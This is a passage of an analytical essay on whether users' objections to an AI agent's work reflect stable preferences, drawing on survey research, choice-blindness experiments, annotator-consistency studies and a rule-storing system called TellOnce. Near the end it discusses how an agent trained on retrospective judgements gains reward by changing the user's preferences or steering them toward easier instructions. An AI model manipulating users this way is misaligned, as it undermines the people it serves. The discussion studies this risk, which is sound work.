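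### Answers from people without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, found a different kind of instability in American political surveys. Interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions two and four years apart. Many people switched sides, but the switches in each direction nearly cancelled out. More surprisingly, answers given four years apart typically agreed about as well as answers given two years apart.

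Real changes of mind should accumulate. If people change their minds at a steady rate and answers given two years apart have a correlation of 0.3, answers given four years apart should have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Converse showed that the data could instead be fit by a stark model in which some people have an opinion and never change it, while everyone else answers at random each time.

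Suppose 30% of people have a fixed opinion, evenly split between yes and no, and the other 70% answer yes or no at random each time, with equal probability. The correlation between any two interviews will be 0.3, however far apart they are. In both interviews, 65% of people will give the same answer, but more than half of those will have done so by luck. Even among people who give the same answer three times, about 37% will be guessing. So if a user complained about archived drafts a second time only because the agent kept asking, the complaint would be weaker evidence of a stable preference than it looks.

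Later researchers offered a less bleak account. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the political scientist John Zaller's argument that people hold many conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On this account, an unstable answer is a constructed preference, which contains some information about what the person cares about. Two conflicting answers alone don't show whether someone drew on different considerations or had none. But if rewording the question shifts most people's answers in the same direction, they are probably responding to something in the new wording, whereas the answers of people with no view should scatter.

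Survey designers have long known that offering a "don't know" option reduces non-attitudes. Research that Ghafouri and colleagues cite found that adding this option changes the pattern of answers dramatically. Users who can ignore an agent's work already have a similar option. When they stay silent, the developer misses many real objections but also avoids collecting some that reflect no real preference.

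### Defending a choice one did not make

Written complaints often include a reason, which developers value because it suggests what other cases the complaint applies to. Experiments on *choice blindness* raise doubts about such reasons. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice, but in 3 of the 15 rounds used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected.

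Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. When they missed a swap, participants explained why they preferred a face they hadn't chosen, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen lacked.

The same group later repeated the trick in a supermarket with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and missed many even when the two flavours were very different. In a survey on moral questions, most participants accepted at least one answer that the researchers had secretly reversed, and many argued for the reversed position. In a 2014 follow-up with faces, participants who saw the same pairs again were more likely to choose the face they wrongly believed they had chosen before.

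That last result complicates the test of asking again a month later. People can keep a preference that began as a mistake about what they had chosen, so a user who repeats an objection may not have held it before first complaining. An agent that repeated a user's instruction back to them incorrectly might create a lasting preference in the same way.

Choice blindness raises doubts about the user's explanation in the folder example, but not about whether they took the drafts out of the archive. The user wrote that the agent should have left the drafts alone, but they may have been annoyed by something else, such as an unfamiliar folder on the desktop, and complained about the drafts because that seemed sensible. A later job could help to settle this. If the drafts were the real reason, the user should object again when the agent archives drafts, even if it leaves the desktop unchanged.

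The experiments probably exaggerate how unreliable users' reasons are. Participants had only just seen the faces, little depended on their choices, and they had no reason to suspect a trick. Users know their own files much better and would probably notice if someone swapped them. Participants who didn't report a swap may also have had a real preference but forgotten the face or been too polite to object.

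### Annotators who contradict themselves

Most of this evidence comes from gamblers, shoppers and voters. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problems in the kind of data used to train language models. They argue that researchers have put much effort into combining people's judgements but have hardly checked whether those judgements express preferences at all.

They sort annotations into four classes: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator not reading the response. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, although it may not have settled yet. A developer should discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences with caution, fix the causes of measurement artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

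To decide between the classes, they propose four tests of consistency:

- *Temporal*: whether a person gives the same item a similar score on another occasion.
- *Framing*: whether the score survives a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone.
- *Order*: whether a person still prefers the same response when the two appear in the opposite order.
- *Cross-item*: whether a person takes a coherent position across different items about the same value.

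On a 100-point scale, for example, a person's temporal consistency can be measured as the share of repeated items whose two scores are within 15 points. None of these tests detects someone who consistently misunderstands the question. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the temporal test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies. They report 683 pairs of scores in which the same person rated replies to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. A robustness check on a much larger set of pairs gives about 55%, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Neither figure cleanly measures inconsistency. In about half of the 136 pairs, the chatbot's two replies differed, and different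 replies can deserve different scores.

Only 44 of the pairs had the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers classified these by hand.

| Class | Cases | Example of the chatbot's reply | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in response to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
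| Measurement artifact | 4 | The user's question, repeated word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

The greeting is a striking case because it is hard to imagine a view of "Hi there!" that would justify scores of both 10 and 100. But the classes depend heavily on the researchers' own sense of what people could care about. The researchers classed all 18 contradictions about small talk as non-attitudes, but none of those about opinions, values or set tasks. The classes also don't account for an annotator who learned something between the two scores. A user who objected to archived drafts one month and accepted them the next would presumably count as having constructed a preference, even if they had changed their mind for a good reason. And because the researchers selected these 44 cases for being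 contradictory, the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

For the framing test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent requests. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

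Averaging removes some of this instability. On a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average hardly changed, from 48.2 to 49.3. On the reactor pair, however, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Collecting more ratings would help with the software questions, but for the reactor questions it would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

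### What removing inconsistent annotators changes

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. For these figures, they used another measure of inconsistency, dividing the variance of each person's scores on one theme, such as self-harm, by the typical variance of random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores within the theme vary about as much as a random selection would.

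The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference between the average ratings given by the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points, assuming both halves rated the same number of prompts.

To study verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view. Compared with the verdicts of all annotators, 17 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The total is 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts, or about 18.7%, so the headline figure of 18.6% may include both. If so, keeping only the consistent annotators would flip about 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot for judgements about safety.

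Annotators with more consistent scores also judged the prompts to be more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements instead of merely adding noise. Alternatively, some of the apparently inconsistent annotators may be making finer distinctions. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and a person who gives every prompt about self-harm a 95 will tend to score as more consistent than one who separates the mild from the severe. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

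They concede that many judgements, particularly between a clearly better response and a clearly worse one, probably rest on stable preferences. They also accept that constructed preferences have some value. An annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it.

The concession is plausible, but their data don't test it directly. In PRISM, one person scored the same accurate answer about burying a geocache both 89 and 15, so people may score even a clearly good answer inconsistently on a 100-point scale. Choosing between that answer and a wrong one would presumably be easier. By the same reasoning, users' reports that a program crashes should be more stable than their views on where drafts belong.

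### Criteria that shift while people grade

People can also revise what they are looking for as they judge. Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners using a tool to set up automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. They added criteria when they found unexpected faults, and reinterpreted existing ones in light of the model's outputs. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*.

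People may have been discovering criteria they already held, since they often can't list every fault they would mind before they see it. But some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people saw, which looks more like construction. Nine people are too few to settle the question. A stronger test would give two groups the same outputs in different orders and compare their final criteria, which should be much the same if people discovered them.

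Either way, one person may grade the same kind of output by different standards at the start and end of a session. Users' reactions could drift in the same way over several months. After the trouble with the archive, the user in the folder example will probably check what has happened to the drafts whenever the agent tidies anything. If they then complain about where a draft is, when they would once have ignored it, the agent's first mistake has helped create the standard they use to judge its later work.

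### From annotators to users

These studies looked at annotators, who score outputs that don't affect them, and not at users reacting to an agent's changes to their own work. Non-attitudes should be rarer in users' unprompted edits and undos than in ratings people give as part of their job.

Having a stake in the result doesn't necessarily make users' preferences more stable. Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment used real money and careful instructions, and most choices of the safer bet still ended in a reversal. A stake gives people a reason to think about the result, but they may still think about whichever part they notice first. People also often delegate unfamiliar work, where Slovic would expect them to construct their preferences.

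Users know things that annotators don't. Someone who has kept drafts in the same folder for ten years has had plenty of time to find out whether it suits them. If they object when an agent moves the drafts to an archive, they may be putting that preference into words for the first time, but the long habit is evidence that they already had it. A first-time user of a design tool who dislikes the agent's layout has no comparable history.

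The difference is hard to measure because users rarely face the same result twice. Annotators can score a repeated item after twenty others and may not recognise it, but a user who has already repaired a folder will recognise the problem if the agent disarranges it the same way again. Recurring jobs come closest to a natural test. If the agent tidies the same folder every Friday, a developer can see whether the user keeps taking new drafts out of the archive, even though nobody prompts them and the wording of the summary changes each week.

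## Whether one objection should become a standing rule

If a user takes new drafts out of the archive every Friday, the agent should plainly stop archiving them. Usually the agent has less to go on. The user objects once, and the agent must decide what to do next Friday. Training on that objection, or storing it as a rule, relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The reaction expresses an evaluation of what the agent did.
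2. The user would make the same evaluation if the agent did the same thing again.
3. The evaluation extends to similar cases, such as other drafts and other folders.
4. The user's later judgement has authority over their earlier request.

If all four premises are true, the agent should leave drafts alone from now on. But if each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

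### What the objection evaluates

A user's reaction may not be a judgment of the agent's work. People undo changes to compare versions, edit letters because a client has phoned, and answer feedback forms out of politeness. Some reactions, though, take effort. A user who opens the archive unprompted, moves three files back and writes a message about it must want something. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a thumbs-down on a pop-up window, which takes no effort.

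Even a reaction that takes effort leaves out the user's reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference gives little to learn from, because it only ranks one option above another. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. The user in the folder example might judge the folder by how tidy it looks and by how quickly they can find current work. This week a deadline is close and finding things matters more, so the user moves the drafts back. The log records the three moves but not the weighing behind them, and next month the user may weigh the same values differently.

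### How much a repeated objection proves

A user may sincerely object to an action once but not mind it another time. A second objection is evidence that the preference is stable, and invented numbers can illustrate how strong that evidence is. Suppose that after a user first objects to an agent archiving drafts, the user's preference is equally likely to be stable or momentary. If the agent archives drafts again, a user with a stable preference objects 90% of the time, and a user whose preference was momentary objects 30% of the time. A second objection would then raise the probability of a stable preference from 50% to 75%.

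Each new objection is three times as likely from a user with a stable preference as from a user without one, so it triples the odds that the preference is stable. The odds rise from 1:1 (50%) to 3:1 (75%) after one recurrence and to 9:1 (90%) after two.

A job that draws no objection is strong evidence that the preference was momentary. Such a job has a probability of 10% if the preference is stable and 70% if it was momentary, so it divides the odds of a stable preference by seven. After two recurrences, one such job would lower the chance of a stable preference from 90% to 56%. This assumes that the user looked. If users notice only half of what the agent archives, a job without an objection lowers a 50% chance to 39%, compared with 12.5% if they notice everything.

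The calculation also treats each job as an independent test, which may overstate the evidence. If the agent's summary always lists the drafts first, the same cue could produce the same momentary objection every week. If this raises the recurrence rate of momentary preferences from 30% to 75%, two recurrences would raise the chance that the preference is stable to only 59%. Even ten objections to identical summaries may show little more than the effect of the summary.

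If an agent stops archiving drafts after one objection, the user never gets the chance to accept an archived draft. The rule then looks successful because nobody complains, even if the user no longer minds having drafts archived.

### Measuring the real rates

The 90% and 30% could be replaced by measurements. Researchers could recruit people who already let an agent tidy their folders and wait for them to react to a result. They would then show each person a working copy of the folder as the agent had left it, once after a week, again after a month and again after three months. At each showing they would randomise two things:

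- **Order.** The summary lists the drafts either first or last.
- **Default.** Either the drafts are in the archive and one click restores them, or they are still in the folder and one click archives them.

A user with a stable preference should end up with the drafts in the folder every time. Someone who leaves the drafts wherever they find them doesn't care enough to move them. If a user moves the drafts back only when the summary lists them first, the objection probably comes partly from the summary.

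This adapts the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for annotators. They also expect genuine preferences to predict what people choose, so the researchers could check whether users archive their own drafts when they work without an agent.

The study needs at least three showings to estimate three unknowns, which are the share of objectors whose preference is stable and the recurrence rate in each group. With the invented numbers above, 60% of users across the two groups would object at the first showing, but the same would happen if every user had a 60% chance of objecting. A second showing helps tell these cases apart, because 45% of the mixed population would object both times, compared with 36% of the uniform one. Three showings are enough only if the rates stay the same and one objection doesn't itself make the next more likely.

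That last assumption is doubtful, because people sometimes stick to a choice only because they believe they made it. A comparison group should therefore see the result for the first time at three months. The researchers should also re-test people who raised no objection at first. If many of them object later, the first reaction was a poor guide to later views, whether or not the person objected. The researchers should also ask what changed in between, since some users will have changed their minds for a reason.

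### From one folder to the next

Even if the user would object again, the agent still has to decide which cases are similar enough for the rule to cover. That depends on why the user wanted the drafts, which the agent can't tell from the three restored files alone. If the user was still working on them, the rule should cover a half-finished invoice but not the drafts of a report they sent last year. If they keep drafts as a record of how their thinking developed, the rule should cover the report drafts but not the invoice.

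Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that judgements people make in one context are unlikely to generalise to others. An annotator's rating of how well a reply follows instructions applies to that kind of reply and doesn't measure what is good for the annotator overall. But they accept reward learning for narrow jobs, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know roughly how they would weigh the considerations involved. Tidying the same folder every Friday is such a job, though managing all of someone's files probably isn't.

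A developer could let the reward depend on the context *c* as well as the state *s*, so that archiving a draft is bad in one folder and fine in another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a side effect if the agent then maximises the total over time:

total = sum of R(s, c) over all steps

Such an agent gets more reward by spending more time in contexts where rewards are high. For example, it could steer the user towards instructions that are easier to satisfy. Rules in a written record create less of this incentive, as long as nobody trains the agent to maximise its score for following them.

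### How TellOnce turns a correction into a check

CIPHER stored a description of a user's taste after each substantial edit. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works from users' messages to coding agents and does more to determine how broadly each correction applies. The system leaves the agent's model unchanged.

A language model first reads only the user's latest message and looks for anything that could be a lasting correction. When in doubt, it passes the message on. In the next step, the system reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what they still accept, and it must support its interpretation with exact quotations from the user's message. The system then decides whether to store a rule. "Refactor this file" is only a task. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary limit. "In this project, do not add new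 dependencies" becomes a rule for the project, even if the user has said it only once. If the scope remains unclear, the system stores no active rule.

The system next tries to turn the rule into a check. An ordinary program can enforce a simple rule such as a word limit, while a language model has to judge rules that depend on meaning. For each proposed check, the system writes three to nine test cases covering compliance, violation and situations where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The system activates the check only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gives the right result on every case. Otherwise it revises the proposal up to three times. If that fails, the rule stays in use as written guidance, provided it is clear.

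In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the agent to keep comments that explain why a workaround is needed. The agent passes if it rewords such a comment, but fails if it keeps the workaround and deletes the explanation, and the system can then ask for a revision. If the original comment is missing from the evidence, the result is "unknown", which the system doesn't count as compliance.

TellOnce might turn the complaint about drafts into a rule for that folder, or it might store no rule because the complaint's scope is too unclear. The user wrote that the agent should have left the drafts alone, but didn't mention next time or other folders. The three restored files alone couldn't support a rule, because every rule has to be based on the user's words.

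### What the compliance figures measure

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether giving an agent a user's past corrections is enough to change what it does. In two months of one programmer's sessions with coding agents, they found 142 cases where a correction could be matched to behaviour that violated it. They set aside 19 of these as test tasks, with 29 things to check, and built the rules and memories from the rest. The table gives the average over six models.

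| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Agents given every rule still broke nearly half of them. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. Choosing the relevant rules for them made no real difference, so the improvement to 70.1% probably came from the explicit conditions and the checking.

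The main experiments used simulated users and two sets of tasks, one of them travel planning. After a learning phase, the researchers froze what each system had stored and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. With TellOnce, agents violated at least one preference in 13% to 15% of the travel requests, depending on the model, compared with 16% to 37% for the best competing memory system. On the other set, the rates were 35% to 69% with TellOnce and 74% to 88% with the best competitor. Task scores were broadly similar.

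These are large gains, but the same language model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users' feedback, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the violations. It scored them without being given the name of the system under test. Still, if the model tends to misread a certain kind of preference, TellOnce would have corrected its work to fit the same misreading used in scoring.

In a separate test with clearly worded instructions, the system accepted 113 of the 120 that should last as standing rules and rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task. Real corrections are harder to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated-user method with five real researchers, the method was good at judging when the researcher would object, but its feedback identified the preference behind the objection in only 67% of cases.

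None of these experiments tests whether users still want a rule later. For the test on the programmer's sessions, the researchers kept only preferences that reflected a recurring source of friction, which excluded one-off objections. The simulated users had fixed profiles, so their preferences didn't change. During the final tests, nobody could tell the agent to drop a rule. The results are good evidence that a system can carry a lasting preference into later tasks. The researchers did test revising rules on a small set of prepared cases, but they acknowledge that they haven't studied long interactions in which a user's preferences keep changing.

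### The user before and the user after

The user who typed "tidy this folder" seems to disagree with the same user who later retrieved the drafts. The case for siding with the later user is that they know more, having seen the folder without its drafts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a family of methods based on this idea, in which an AI system aims for the preferences a person would have if they were better informed. This seems right when the only change is that the person has learned something.

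A similar idea appears in the debate about nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Putting the healthy dishes at the top of a menu is a nudge, and putting the drafts at the top of a summary arguably is too. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test, under which a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and no biases. A user's hurried reaction to a finished job is much weaker evidence than their judgment under those conditions would be.

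But the test has trouble even with an ideal judge. As Pettigrew recounts, Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul noticed that a nudge can change the values of the person who later judges it. Pettigrew's example is someone who prefers not to have children until the government nudges them into adopting. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, yet it still seems wrong for the government to have nudged them. Paul calls an experience that changes a person's values in this way *personally transformative*.

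Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalize the problem by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI system can affect. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them makes him want more. Each showing is worth −100 under his original reward function and 100 under his new one. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the system shows him conspiracy theories three times.

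| Whose judgement counts | Total for three showings |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 |

Letting the final Bob judge everything gives the system the strongest incentive to change him. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for language models resembles this objective, since annotators judge outputs in retrospect. Edits, undos and complaints are also retrospective judgments. An agent trained on them is rewarded when the user comes to like what it does, whether it got there by improving the work or by changing the user.

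What a user wanted earlier also counts, especially if they made a plan. In another example from the same paper, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first request was meant to guard against exactly this, so the second can't simply cancel it.

Always following a person's earlier preferences fails too. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing in them, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

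Perhaps neither side has special authority. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a writer, Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the book would then fall short of them, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had. She would regret either choice, so later regret doesn't prove that the other choice was better. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and giving each one's values some weight. Those weights are hard to set, and an agent's developer seems poorly placed to set them.

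Carroll and colleagues offer a rule that needs no weights. The agent may act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates its behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(agent's policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU is expected total reward. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that can't be improved according to one reward function without getting worse according to another. In the folder example, the agent sensibly archives the other nine files, since both the earlier and the later user are presumably glad to see them go, and leaves the drafts. With Bob it does nothing, which also seems right. But if doing nothing means not ordering Alice's meal, her earlier self gets a permanent veto. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either permits influence the person may not want or is too cautious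 to be much use.

Most reactions to an agent's work can be understood without a theory of changing selves. Losing access to drafts for a morning hardly transforms anyone. It matters more whether the earlier request covered the case. "Tidy this folder" didn't say what to do with drafts, so the later objection adds to the request without overruling it. But Alice's first request anticipated her later request for fast food, so an assistant that simply obeyed the latest message would fail her. TellOnce tells the agent to put current instructions above stored rules, so it would apparently have the agent order the fast food.

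Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge the assistant by a shared ideal of good assistance. On their account, a good assistant takes a person's values seriously even when an immediate request conflicts with them, leaves room for those values to change, and doesn't manipulate them. An assistant could meet that standard by reminding Alice what she had asked for and why, then letting her decide. This doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later Alice is right, but the assistant avoids choosing for her.

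### Doing what the user asks now

Even if the user formed the objection on the spot, and a different summary would have left them content, the agent should still restore the drafts if the user asks. The files belong to the user, the user wants them now, and restoring them harms nobody. These reasons hold whether or not the user would ask again next month or object to the same thing in another folder.

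Whether one objection should become a standing rule depends on how likely the user is to object next time and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If wrongly archiving a draft is as bad as needlessly leaving one in the folder, a rule to leave drafts alone makes sense only when the chance of another objection is above 50%. A momentary preference that recurs 30% of the time wouldn't justify the rule.

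In the earlier illustration, though, the two mistakes were far from equal. Archiving a draft that the user needed cost them 5 points overall, while clearing away one they didn't need gained them 1. The agent should then leave drafts alone whenever

5p > 1 − p

which means whenever *p* is above one in six. Even a momentary preference passes. The agent would be right to leave the drafts where they are, as a precaution against an expensive mistake, although the user probably wouldn't object if it archived them. A developer who recorded this caution as a preference would have the wrong reason on file, and the agent would keep the rule even once the mistake had become cheap.

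Unlike an ordinary training label, a written record can distinguish one objection from a standing rule by including the date and any uncertainty about what the user wants. For example, the agent can write that on a certain date the user wanted three drafts back in one folder, that it is leaving drafts there alone for now, and that it should ask again in a few months.
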